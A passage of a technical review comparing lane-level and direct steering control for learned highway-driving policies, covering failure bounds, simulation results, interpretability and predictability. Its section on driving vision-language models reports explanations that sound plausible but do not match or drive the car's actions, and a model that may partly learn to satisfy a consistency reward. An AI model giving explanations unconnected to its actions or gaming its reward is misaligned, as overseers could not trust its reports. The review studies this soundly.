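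P(failure) ≤ c^T · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

In the paper's example, three events each have a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and c is 1.1, so the bound on the probability of failure is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

If none of T events occurs in m random examples, each event has a probability of at most 4·ln(T/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. For three events and 95% confidence, about 16 million examples are enough to limit each probability to 10⁻⁶. Testing a single network for a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. At ten independent examples per second, the first test would take 19 days and the second about 3 billion years.

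The result depends heavily on c. Suppose heavy spray from the road tends to cause all three events, so that once one happens, each of the others has a 50% chance. The true probability of failure is then 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 200 billion times the calculated bound. The 16 million examples wouldn't reveal this, because none of the events occurs in them. Engineers would have to justify their value of c in some other way.

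There is also a remainder for the system as a whole:

P(system fails) ≤ 2 · [ P(g₁) + … + P(g_k) ] + P(system fails | all modules work)

Here g₁ to g_k are failures of the k modules, and the formula assumes that all modules work at least half the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the last term for events such as an exploding tyre and assume that it is close to zero. But the term also covers everything the designers left out of the modules. For example, if the perception software reports only vehicles, every module can work as intended and the car will still hit debris in the lane.

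This result is also weaker evidence for lane-level control than it seems. The large saving comes from failures that require several things to go wrong together. A lane-level policy and its steering controller work in sequence, so a serious mistake in either one alone can cause a crash. The calculation applies only if another component, such as a check on lane changes, can catch the policy's mistakes.

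### Objections to the theoretical case

Both papers come from people at Mobileye, a seller of driver-assistance systems co-founded by Amnon Shashua. The company has an interest in the modular approach, though this doesn't make the proofs wrong. The second paper proves that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples in certain constructed cases, but the proof doesn't establish whether highway driving is one of them.

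The bounds also cover only the number of examples, not how hard they are to obtain. A simulator can easily produce millions of overtakes, and a network already trained on a large collection of driving videos may need much less data to learn a new task. This weakens the argument about training, but engineers still need about 1/ε test cases when they can only observe whether the whole system succeeds or fails.

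The objection that matters most for the choice of action interface is that a restricted policy may be unable to drive well however much it learns. One can divide the shortfall of a trained policy into two parts:

shortfall = (best possible driving − best driving the interface allows) + (best driving the interface allows − what the policy learned)

Fewer and longer actions tend to shrink the second part, but they can increase the first. The two papers deal only with the second.

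The experiment by Mirchevska and colleagues shows how differences in ease of learning can go unnoticed. Their gap-choosing agent and their lane-action agent each learned from a fixed batch of about 500,000 steps, or 150 hours of simulated driving, without any further trial and error. They then drove in 80 random scenes with 10 to 80 other vehicles. The two were about equally fast, ahead of three other drivers. An agent that always took the gap it could reach fastest came third, the simulator's own driver, which uses the Intelligent Driver Model, came fourth, and an agent that chose at random came last.

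The short list of lane actions did not make the driving worse in ordinary traffic. Its weakness appeared only in the two constructed scenes described earlier. In one of them, the car had to brake first and drop back into a gap in the middle lane, which temporarily lowered its reward. A test that reports average speed in random traffic could easily fail to reveal such a weakness.

### Options compared with continuous setpoints

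De Cooman and Suykens compared four kinds of policy on a simulated three-lane highway with straight and curved sections. Three used the single, combined and hybrid options described earlier. The fourth, the baseline, output continuous changes in speed and sideways position. The reward penalized following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and failing to keep right, with an extra penalty for collisions. Because reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, they trained each kind of policy ten times with different random seeds, for 300 episodes of up to 5,000 steps.

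The hybrid policies earned the highest average reward and varied the least between runs. The hybrid and continuous policies stopped improving after about 200,000 steps. The policies with single options learned much more slowly and may not have finished learning when training ended. Training took the least computing time with the continuous policies, and roughly 10% longer with single options, 20% longer with combined options and 30% longer with hybrid options, although better code might narrow the gap. No policy crashed during training or evaluation.

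De Cooman and Suykens then tested the best of the ten policies of each kind in light to very dense traffic. All four performed similarly, and all did better than a cautious driver based on the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. In traffic denser than any they had trained in, the hybrid and continuous policies did slightly better than the other two.

When overtaking a slower vehicle with options, the car moved over gradually and settled in the new lane without overshooting. The continuous policy's lane changes were often too abrupt, even though its training included a smoothness penalty, and their duration varied more. The policies with single or combined options changed speed in small jumps, which made the ride less comfortable. The hybrid policy was the smoothest overall.

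The policies with the shortest list of manoeuvres learned most slowly, and the continuous ones learned as quickly as the best hierarchical ones, so these results don't support the simple claim that a list of manoeuvres is easier to learn. The two kinds of policy that learned quickly and coped best with dense traffic were also the two that could set any speed. This suggests that the coarse speed steps were a handicap, while fixed lane-change manoeuvres did little harm and made the ride smoother.

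The experiment does not test direct control, because the continuous policy outputs setpoints and never steers. It also does not show which action interface is safer, because all four policies operate within the same safety bounds and the lack of crashes is evidence only for those bounds. With the bounds in place, none of the policies has to learn from rare accidents, and avoiding that problem is supposed to be a main advantage of the hierarchical split.

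The reward may also slightly favour the options, because it penalizes drifting from the lane centre and the lane-change options always steer to a lane centre. Testing only the best of ten policies gives little evidence of how reliably each method produces a good one.

### Policies that output steering

Jin and colleagues compared their two-level system with several others, including a policy that outputs steering and acceleration directly and a lane-level policy with PID controllers below it. The direct policy learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The input was a list of vehicle positions and speeds. Each system trained for 2,000 episodes in a three-lane version of highway-env with five random seeds, then drove 100 test episodes of up to 100 seconds.

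| System | Reward per episode | Average speed | Lane changes per episode | Average steering angle | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct steering and acceleration | 68.2 | 8.9 m/s | 1.1 | 4.9° | 0.01% |
| Lane-level actions with PID controllers | 72.7 | 10.4 m/s | 6.2 | 1.3° | 0.33% |
| Two learned levels | 85.0 | 12.7 m/s | 8.2 | 0.7° | 0.07% |
| Two learned levels with safety checks | 89.1 | 12.6 m/s | 8.0 | 0.7° | 0.03% |

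The lane-level policy learned faster than any other system but stopped improving at a fairly low reward. The direct policy learned more slowly and ended with an even lower reward. It steered far more than the others, although it rarely changed lanes. It also strayed an average of 22 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 9 for the lane-level policy. This is what one would expect if stabilizing the car is hard to learn.

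The direct policy, however, had the lowest collision rate in the table, and the lane-level policy had the highest, 33 times as high. (A rate of 0.01% can't be a share of 100 episodes, so only the ratios are informative.) Jin and colleagues consider the direct policy too cautious, and it did drive slowly and seldom change lanes. But even per lane change, it had about a sixth as many collisions as the lane-level policy. In tests with traffic from HighD, a set of vehicle movements recorded on German motorways, the direct policy again had the lower collision rate, 0.02% compared with 0.20%.

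The gap in reward between direct and lane-level control is also much smaller than the gap between either of them and the system with two learned levels. So the study is good evidence for dividing the task into levels, but much weaker evidence for leaving the lower level to a classic controller. PPO may also have been at a disadvantage because it discards its experience after each round of updates. The two-level system stores and reuses its experience, so it learns more from 2,000 episodes.

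Zhang and colleagues tested exploration more directly. Their car starts in the left lane with one slow vehicle ahead and another beside it. To get past them, it has to brake, move behind the second vehicle and change lanes twice. They compared the hierarchical system described earlier, which has a learned lower policy, with a direct policy that chose among the same nine pairs of steering and acceleration.

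In 300 test episodes, the direct policy never passed the slow vehicles and never crashed. The hierarchical system passed them in 97.67% of episodes and had an accident in 2.33%. Its average speed was 13.4 m/s, compared with 10.3 m/s for the direct policy. More random actions early in training did not help the direct policy. It had learned to follow the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, which is sensible but earns less reward over the whole episode.

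Part of this difference may come from the discount factor, which was only 0.8. The lower policy makes two decisions a second, and if the direct policy did the same, a reward nine seconds away counted for only 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%, of its value. Getting past the slow vehicles took roughly nine seconds, so the direct policy had almost no reason to brake first. With the factor of 0.99 that De Cooman and Suykens used, the same reward would have counted for 83%. During training, the hierarchical system's upper policy could set a new goal only after reaching the previous one. If the program discounted rewards once per goal, later rewards counted for much more than they did for the direct policy. The experiment shows a real advantage of longer actions, but a direct policy with a higher discount factor might have done much better than 0%.

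### How finely to divide the steering

The direct policy in that study was also handicapped because it could not turn the wheels by less than 3.6 degrees. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its policies learned by driving among copies of themselves, choosing from a list of steering angles and accelerations. At first they struggled to keep the car aligned with the road because the simulator, PufferDrive, offered only sharp steering angles. The researchers replaced some of the sharpest angles with smaller ones, the smallest being 2 degrees. Even 2 degrees would be far too coarse on a motorway. At 30 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, it would require a sideways acceleration of about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide.

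*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) divides the change in forward position, sideways position and heading into 256 steps each, which gives almost 17 million combinations. Reinforcement learning still had a high success rate with coarser steps, but the policy could no longer imitate recorded drivers accurately, while finer steps made exploration considerably harder. Contreras and colleagues nevertheless cite earlier work in which a finer division improved reinforcement learning, partly by making network updates less noisy. The best number of steps probably depends on the task and the training method.

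Jitter can also interfere with learning. In an overtaking test in *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), the policy outputs only the steering, and the episode ends when the car crosses the edge of a narrow lane by more than a small tolerance. Small, rapid steering movements ended many attempts before the car had passed the two vehicles it had to overtake. A policy that keeps failing this way gets little practice at the later part of the overtake. A classic steering controller would largely avoid this problem, as long as the policy didn't keep changing its target lane.

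### Learned policies compared with classic planning

Model predictive control can also choose lanes. Lin and colleagues compared it with their learned policy, which outputs a lane decision and an acceleration, using nearly the same goals for both. On a simulated two-lane road, the learned policy had an average speed of 14.34 m/s and an average cost of 27.73, compared with 13.95 m/s and 38.46 for model predictive control. Neither had a collision. In denser traffic, the learned policy had a collision rate of 0.2%, while model predictive control still had no collisions.

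The 28% difference in cost is better evidence for the value of looking ahead than for the value of learning. The classic method looked only five steps of 0.1 seconds ahead, and half a second is too short to judge whether a lane change will help. The learned policy used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward five seconds away still counted for about 60% of its full value. Both methods also changed lanes instantly in the simulation, so neither had to steer.

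Zhang, Li and Zhou (2026) come closer to direct control in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control*. Their policy chooses a lane and outputs both forward and sideways acceleration. They report better safety and comfort than with the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. One likely reason is that MOBIL doesn't adjust the car's speed to reach a gap. If a vehicle in the next lane stays level with the car, MOBIL keeps rejecting the lane change, even though slowing slightly would open a space behind that vehicle.

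The simulated car is a point that can accelerate sideways, so this is still not a test of learned steering. The reward also includes a hand-written rule that marks the lane with the faster vehicle ahead as ideal, so the policy doesn't have to learn this. The action names are a little misleading, because "left" allows only leftward acceleration. To end a lane change to the left, the policy has to select "right" for a while to stop the car's sideways movement.

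### What simulated traffic cannot show

All of these comparisons took place in simulation, and the simulators leave out much of what makes steering hard. De Cooman and Suykens used the kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip, and Lin and colleagues didn't simulate steering at all. A real car also has steering delays, meets crosswinds and handles differently when fully loaded. Engineers can design a classic controller to tolerate such changes, whereas a policy that learned to steer in a simple simulator may never have been trained on them. Simulation probably makes direct control look better than it would on the road.

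The studies also used low speeds. Average speeds in the study by Jin and colleagues were about 9 to 13 m/s in highway-env and about 10 to 16 m/s with the HighD traffic, and Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill set a target of 15 m/s. The effect of a steering error grows with the square of the speed, so these results don't show how well a direct policy would keep its lane at 30 m/s.

The other drivers in most of these simulators are also too predictable. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL or similar rules, which a policy can learn to exploit, for instance by cutting in closely because the car behind always brakes. Recorded traffic such as HighD contains real human driving, but the recorded vehicles follow the same paths whatever the test car does, unless the software makes them respond. Neither kind of traffic shows how people would react to an unfamiliar automated car.

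The tests are much too short to measure how often a good system crashes. In the test with the two slow vehicles, the direct policy had no accidents in 300 episodes of about 25 seconds. With 95% confidence, this only rules out accident rates above about 1% per episode, so the result is compatible with a crash every 42 minutes of driving.

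## Interpretability of lane-level and direct control

Suppose the car behind the truck starts to move left. A passenger may wonder whether it is overtaking or, say, avoiding debris. An engineer may want to know why the policy chose to overtake now instead of waiting for the faster car to pass. If the two cars collide, an investigator has to find out which part of the system failed. A design can make one of these questions easy to answer but barely help with another.

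The name of a lane-level action, such as "change left", correctly describes what the car is doing and helps investigators, but it doesn't explain why the policy chose that action. The usual argument for hierarchical control doesn't separate the two, and holds that people can understand the system because they understand the names of its actions. De Cooman and Suykens give a careful version of this argument. They consider policies over options easier to interpret because the active option immediately shows which manoeuvre the car is performing. They also expect the public to trust such a car more because it performs only predefined manoeuvres, which can build on familiar features such as cruise control.

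### The network behind the name

A Q-network with the Ford agent's 27 inputs, two layers of 128 units and 12 outputs, one for each lane-level action, is as opaque inside as a network with the same inputs and hidden layers that outputs steering and acceleration. The Q-network has about 21,600 parameters and the steering network about 20,400. Both process the positions and speeds of the other vehicles through two layers of arithmetic in which no single number represents "the gap is too small".

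Lane-level actions narrow the question of why a policy acted as it did, because "change left" has only 11 alternatives and the policy may decide just once a second. A direct policy outputs many wheel angles during a lane change, and asking why one of them was 0.4 degrees rather than 0.5 is hardly useful.

### When "slower" makes the car accelerate

The meaning of an action such as braking depends on the controller. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found a mismatch while preparing a formal safety proof for a highway-env case study. The written specification defined braking as deceleration, unless the car had already stopped. But the neural networks supplied with the case study used lane-level actions, so "slower" only lowered a reference speed, which a proportional controller then tracked.

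In their example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s while its reference speed is 20 m/s. The policy picks "slower", the reference drops to 15 m/s, and the car accelerates to reach it. With the controller gain given earlier, the acceleration starts at 8.3 m/s², compared with 16.7 m/s² under the old reference. The action makes the car slower than it would otherwise have been, but anyone who read "slower" in a log would assume the car was braking.

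The details depend on the software version. The source code that Farama publishes steps from the current speed, so the same car would get a target of 5 m/s and brake. But with the default settings, "slower" still speeds up any car below 20 m/s.

Other action names also leave the car's behavior uncertain. "Keep lane" may or may not include braking for the truck, and a planner may reject the "change left" that the policy chose. A name is informative only to the extent that the controller carries out the action it describes. Engineers can measure this by recording each action with the car's motion over the next few seconds and counting how often the two agree.

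Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose three direct actions are to brake, hold the current speed or accelerate. Each action sets an acceleration, so no controller can make the car speed up when the network outputs "brake". Actions can therefore have readable names without a hierarchy. Direct steering actions are harder to name, because "two degrees left" could be part of a lane change, a bend or a correction.

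### Finding the part that failed

Hierarchical control gives an investigator more intermediate outputs to inspect. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a faster car and they collide. The log contains the list of detected vehicles, the chosen action, the setpoints, the steering commands and the resulting motion. If the list put the faster car 150 metres back when it was 20 metres back, perception failed. If the list was right and the policy still chose "change left", the policy was at fault. If the gap was large enough for a five-second lane change but the controller took eight seconds, the controller is the likely cause.

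The investigator can still separate perception from driving with a direct policy that receives the same list. But one network both decides and steers, so it may be unclear whether the car was overtaking or had drifted across the line. If the network also processes the camera images, there may be no list to check either.

Some failures aren't caused by any single part. For example, a policy trained on highway-env's one-second lane changes could fail when paired with a slower controller, even though both parts worked as designed. The names in the log would be accurate, but an investigator would still have to work out that the two parts were mismatched.

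Replaying a crash with a different action helps explain it under both lane-level and direct control. Prebet and colleagues did this with networks that chose accelerations directly. Where braking would have prevented the crash, the network's choice was at fault. In 221 cases, the simulated car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, although their proof had ruled out such crashes. They traced these crashes to the simulator's time steps, which were too coarse. With finer steps, the braking car no longer crashed, but almost all the crashes under the network's own control remained.

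### Values, attention and changed inputs

The simplest clue to why a Q-network chose an action is the list of values it computed. In the earlier example, SLOWER had a value of 5.9 and IDLE 5.5, so the decision was fairly close. These values are faithful in the narrow sense that the policy picks the action with the highest one, but they don't show which vehicle or speed made SLOWER better.

An engineer can test whether an input affected a lane decision by changing only that input and running the network again. If moving a faster car from 45 to 150 metres back changes the output from "keep lane" to "change left", the car's distance affected the decision. The same test works on a direct policy, where the engineer compares steering angles. In an actor-critic system, the engineer could also compare the critic's values, but these are a weaker guide because the actor chooses the action, which may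 not be the one with the highest critic value.

Attention maps promise a more direct answer. In a network with attention, each vehicle gets a score s, and the network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_i = exp(s_i) / [ exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … ]

If the truck has a score of 2, the faster car 1 and a third vehicle 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A display could highlight the truck, but its weight only indicates how strongly its features enter the next stage of the computation. Later layers can discard those features or use them to make an action more or less likely. Removing the truck from the input and checking whether the action changes is a better test of whether the truck affected it.

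Contreras and colleagues deliberately gave up some of this readability. Their lane-level network compresses the information about all vehicles into a fixed number of internal vectors, which makes attention maps harder to extract, and they argue that better performance justifies this. On the highway task, the benefit at the end of training was small: their network averaged 29.25 m/s, compared with 29.08 m/s for an earlier attention network without this compression, and earned slightly less reward (34.66 compared with 36.31). Neither network had any episodes that ended early. The main gain was faster learning, since the new network reached a steady speed within 100,000 training steps and the earlier one needed about 500,000. Designers may therefore give up information about why a policy acts, even when its actions are named.

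### Decision trees and readable programs

A surrogate decision tree is a simple model that imitates the policy. The engineer records many situations and the policy's choice in each, then fits a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the car behind in the left lane closer than 60 metres?" Lane-level actions suit this method because each branch only has to end in one of a few actions. A direct policy would need a much larger tree to approximate its smoothly varying steering in steps.

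The tree explains the policy only where the two agree. If they agree on 99% of decisions and the policy decides once a second, they still differ about 36 times an hour. Those differences may well fall in rare situations, which the recordings cover poorly and investigators care about most. Agreement on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor measure of how far to trust the tree after a crash.

Another solution is to make the decision readable. *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving* (Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta, 2021) reverses the usual hierarchy by having a hand-written program choose the manoeuvre and a learned network carry it out. Separate networks handle driving straight, turning left, turning right, and changing lanes to either side. The program starts a lane change if the route requires it, or if something has blocked the car for longer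 than a set time and there is enough room in the next lane. Because a rule in the program causes each lane change, that rule explains exactly why the car changed lanes. The steering within the manoeuvre remains as hard to explain as before.

Reading a rule can also reveal its faults. The program treats the next lane as clear if there is room for the car plus 2 metres in front and behind. On the motorway, this rule would let the car pull out with the faster car 20 metres back and closing at 6 m/s. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it ignores closing speed, whereas the same mistake in a Q-network might only show up in a test. However, engineers have to write the tactical decisions by hand, which many learned highway drivers are supposed to make unnecessary.

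### Explanations in words

Networks that turn camera images into trajectories can also output intermediate results that people can inspect. For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super can produce a trajectory, a named manoeuvre and a written explanation for the same situation. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page on the Alpamayo models describes such explanations as a way to make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable".

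NVIDIA reports an overlap score of about 75% for the sideways part of Alpamayo 2 Super's named manoeuvres and 62% for the speed part. A high score doesn't establish that the trajectory carries out the named manoeuvre. In some models, the written reasoning can't cause the movement, even if it describes the scene correctly, because the part that plans the trajectory doesn't receive it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* excluded OmniDrive from its tests for this reason.

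Engineers can train a model to make its words and movements agree. For *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA converted each trajectory into simple movements, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compared them with the behaviour described in the model's text. The model received a consistency reward of 1 if both speed and direction matched, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for a small version of the model. Another AI model graded its reasoning from 0 to 5.

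| Training | Reasoning quality | Consistency of text and trajectory | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reward for reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Rewards for reasoning quality and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| The same rewards plus one for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

In the second row, training for better reasoning made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do, so judging explanations by how sensible they sound can be misleading. The consistency reward corrected much of this inaccuracy. But the reward and the test used the same kind of rule-based comparison, so the model may have partly learned to satisfy the rules.

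### Agreement and influence

Text and trajectory can agree without the text having any influence. A network might work out from the images that it should move left, then produce both the words and the movement from that result. To test for influence, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* edited the models' own explanations while leaving the images unchanged. For example, "nudge left" became "nudge right". Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

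Δ = (shift after changing the meaning) − (shift after a paraphrase)

The researchers compared the result with the shift in the trajectory when the model received blank camera images. In a separate test, they checked whether unedited trajectories ended on the side that the text named. The models included two versions of Alpamayo, as well as AutoVLA, another vision-language-action model, which they tested on two sets of scenes.

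| Model and scenes | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Shift after rewriting the stated decision, relative to blank images |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% |

AutoVLA's text matched its movements best but had the least influence on them. Deleting the text changed the trajectory more than rewriting the decision stated in it, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning.

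The test of direction is crude, so Alpamayo's low figures may be less damning than they look. It uses only the trajectory's endpoint, and Alpamayo often describes small movements within a lane. If the endpoint is measured from the car's initial heading, as is usual, a bend can hide such a movement. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres carries a car about 16 metres sideways in six seconds, so a 0.4-metre nudge to the left in a right-hand bend would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right trajectories ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were turns and therefore easier to score.

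*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that how closely a model's reasoning matches its actions does not always indicate how much the reasoning influences them. ORION, another vision-language-action model, had the best match between text and action, but its reasoning had no real effect on its driving. Alpamayo 1.5 had a poorer match, yet its reasoning strongly affected the trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling*, by contrast, describes Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as only weakly connected to its actions.

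The disagreement is partly about what counts as a large effect. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved its trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end. On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 2.1 metres in 0.07 seconds, but moving 2.1 metres sideways would put it across the lane marking. An average distance doesn't distinguish between the two. The scene probably matters too, since Nguyen and colleagues found that visually obvious features limit the text's effect. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons and its trajectory didn't change, but they tested only one scene.

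Chembu and colleagues also tested whether models that drive more accurately understand causes better. They asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have moved if the traffic light had been red. The accuracy of the answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the trajectories (r = −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the roughly 46% expected from random guessing, although unreadable answers counted as wrong. A general-purpose model from the family it builds on answered 71% correctly. The scenes were urban, so these figures may not apply to motorways, where there are fewer kinds of cause to confuse.

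### Making the stated reason the real one

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training explanations from a rule-based planner. The planner outputs a trajectory and a record of the constraints, safety checks and scores that led to it, which software converts into a series of reasoning steps. These steps give the planner's actual reasons, whereas explanations that a language model writes from a recording are only guesses at the driver's reasons. But a network trained on the planner's output could learn to reproduce both the reasons and the trajectories without basing the trajectories on the reasons, so it still needs tests like those above.

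*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) instead adjusts how much the text influences the trajectory. Alpamayo forms its trajectory in several small steps, and the method computes each step once with the reasoning (v₁) and once without it (v₀). It then uses

v = v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀)

The weight w sets how much the text explanation influences the model's driving. With w = 1 the model behaves as it did before the weight was added, and with w = 0 the text has no effect. The paper reports better driving when w varies with the situation. One reason to lower w is that, according to research the paper cites, fewer than half of a driving model's explanations match the scene. Lowering w may improve safety, but the text then explains less of the car's movement. A display that shows the explanation should therefore also show its weight.

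An explanation can also come from a different system than the one driving the car. NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in the cloud, so tests of a large model don't show that the smaller model in a car gives equally faithful reasons. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry event, describes an NVIDIA design that chooses between this model's trajectory and one from classic software. If the design chooses the classic trajectory, the written reason refers to a path the car didn't take.

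### Tests with people

Named actions may help people understand a car, but only testing can show whether they do. De Cooman and Suykens compared rewards, traffic performance and comfort, while Gangopadhyay and colleagues tested ten scenarios that often precede crashes and checked properties of their program. Neither team measured whether passengers or engineers understood its system better than a direct policy, so their claims of better interpretability are plausible but rest on argument. NVIDIA involved people in developing Alpamayo-R1's explanations, and its automatic grading of the training explanations agreed with human evaluation 92% of the time. The comparison with human evaluation checked whether the explanations were correct, but didn't measure what a reader would learn about the car.

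Researchers could test interpretability directly by giving two groups of engineers the same simulated crashes, one group with a log of lane-level actions and the other with only steering and acceleration, and asking them what the car was doing and which part failed. The test should include some misleading labels, such as "slower" when the car then accelerates. Engineers who see only the label could be confidently wrong, while those with the raw numbers would see that the car was speeding up.

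## Predictability of lane-level and direct control

An engineer reading a log after a crash wants to understand what the car did, but the driver approaching at 36 m/s more urgently needs to predict whether the car behind the truck will pull out. Predicting a car's behaviour doesn't require explaining it. A car that always stays behind slow trucks is easy to predict even if nobody knows why its network behaves that way. Conversely, two inequalities explain every lane change MOBIL makes, but a driver behind can hardly guess whether the calculated benefit is just above or just below the threshold of 0.1 m/s².

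### Three kinds of observer

If the policy outputs "change left" and the controller always takes five seconds to move over, monitoring software in the car can read that output and calculate the car's sideways path for those five seconds. If the policy instead outputs a single pair of steering and acceleration values, the software can calculate the path for only the next twentieth of a second, unless it also runs the policy forward in a simulation of the surrounding traffic.

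Other road users see only the car's movement and its indicator. A lane-level action can switch on the indicator before the car starts to change lanes. A direct policy needs an extra output to control the indicator.

In *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue that a safety driver, the person who supervises a self-driving car during tests, can't read steering values in real time and still intervene quickly. They add that a hierarchical system can instead announce that the car will keep its lane for the next two seconds. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it on safety drivers.

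In highway-env, the controller starts steering as soon as the policy picks LANE_LEFT, so displaying the action would give no advance notice. An announcement about the next two seconds is reliable only if the policy sticks to its choice for that long. The agent that Sakib and colleagues built doesn't, because it chooses afresh between basic driving actions and the suggestions of classic planners every 16 milliseconds, or 125 times in two seconds.

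### Measuring predictability

One simple measure of predictability is how much lane-change durations vary. Suppose a driver sees the car begin to move left. If its lane changes take anywhere from two to eight seconds, then two seconds later it could have moved sideways by anywhere from 0.4 to 3.5 metres. If they always take about five seconds, it will have moved about 1.1 metres.

In De Cooman and Suykens's tests, all three policies with options changed lanes in close to the five seconds the designers intended, while the continuous policy's lane changes varied widely in duration. A direct policy has even more freedom over the movement than the continuous policy, which outputs only setpoints, so there is no obvious reason to expect its lane-change durations to vary less.

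A regular duration helps an observer only once the lane change has begun. The start of a lane change was easier to predict with the direct policy tested by Jin and colleagues, which made 1.1 lane changes per episode, compared with 6.2 for the lane-level policy. If the episodes lasted their full 100 seconds, a forecast that the car would not start a lane change in the next five seconds would have been wrong about 6% of the time for the direct policy and 31% for the lane-level policy. Within its lane, the direct policy was less steady. The standard deviation of its steering angle was twice as large (10.5 degrees compared with 5.2), and it accelerated or braked more than twice as hard on average (0.98 m/s² compared with 0.42).

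Another measure is the share of lane changes that the car aborts or reverses. An observer who correctly recognizes a lane change will still be wrong about where the car ends up if it returns to its original lane.

The most general measure is the error of a forecast. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, base theirs on the entropy rate, which is the average amount of new information in each step of the car's path:

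h = lim (1/T) · H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T)

Here X_t is the state at step t, H is the entropy (the uncertainty about the whole sequence), and T grows without limit. An agent that repeats exactly the same path has the lowest possible value. In practice, they train a second network f to forecast the next state and average the logarithm of its squared error:

h ≈ average of log ( f(x_t, a_t) − x_{t+1} )²

They then subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that the policy learns to be predictable. In highway-env, this lowered h from −0.88 for ordinary PPO to −1.51 with the largest weight, so the typical squared error fell by nearly half. The agents achieved this by driving 10% slower and no longer overtaking. Their episodes lasted longer and earned more reward in total, but less per step. In a roundabout, the same method instead made the agents drive through faster and at a constant speed,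 because the roundabout was the main source of complexity.

So a reward for predictability also rewards avoiding unpredictable traffic. For the car behind the truck, that would mean staying there, which is safe and easy to foresee but defeats the purpose of a policy trained to overtake. The measure also suits monitoring software better than the driver behind, because the forecasting network receives the action a_t as an input, while that driver doesn't know which action the policy has chosen. A policy that switched actions at random could score well as long as the result of each action was easy to forecast.

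### Wavering between two lanes

Lane-level actions can make a car unpredictable. A policy that picks from a list has decision boundaries, which are situations where two actions have equal values and a tiny change in the input reverses the choice. Suppose that "keep lane" and "change left" have equal values when the car approaching in the left lane is 66 metres back, and that the value of "change left" rises with that distance. The policy then changes left if the car is 67 metres back but keeps its lane if the car is 65 metres back.

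Now suppose the other driver slows to 30 m/s and remains about 66 metres back. If the sensor error alternates between plus and minus one metre, the policy receives readings that alternate between 67 and 65 metres. A policy that selects a target lane once a second would then alternate between left and right. If a lane change takes five seconds, the car moves only about 20 centimetres in the first second, so it would waver within its lane. The steering controller in highway-env would instead make it swerve across most of a lane and back.

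Errors in the network have the same effect as errors in the sensors. If the network overestimates one of the two values by 0.04, the boundary moves by 2 metres. Training does little to correct this because both actions earn almost the same return near the boundary.

Wavering also depends on how often the policy decides. If the other car keeps closing at 6 m/s, the gap shrinks from 68 to 64 metres in two thirds of a second. A policy that decides once a second makes at most one decision in that time, while one that decides 20 times a second makes about 13.

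Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, describe such behaviour in highway-env, where trained agents often switched between changing lanes and changing speed while simply driving along. They measure it with the action oscillation ratio:

ξ = (steps at which the action differs from the previous one) / (all steps)

A car that makes one clean lane change in 40 one-second steps has a ratio of 5%, since its action changes once at the start and once at the end. The ratio is easy to compute but doesn't distinguish harmful switches from harmless ones. In highway-env, the car has to switch speed repeatedly to follow the truck, which would raise the ratio even if the car never left its lane.

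A direct policy doesn't switch between discrete options. Its network usually responds smoothly, so a one-metre change in the gap changes the wheel angle only slightly. But the car still has to end up in one lane or the other. If a policy's target position shifted smoothly from the right lane to the left as the gap grew from 61 to 71 metres, the car would aim for the lane marking when the gap was 66 metres. Small differences in steering commands can build up until the car is clearly in one lane, but an observer may have to wait longer to see which. Continuous control may therefore replace sudden reversals with hesitant movements, which aren't obviously easier to predict.

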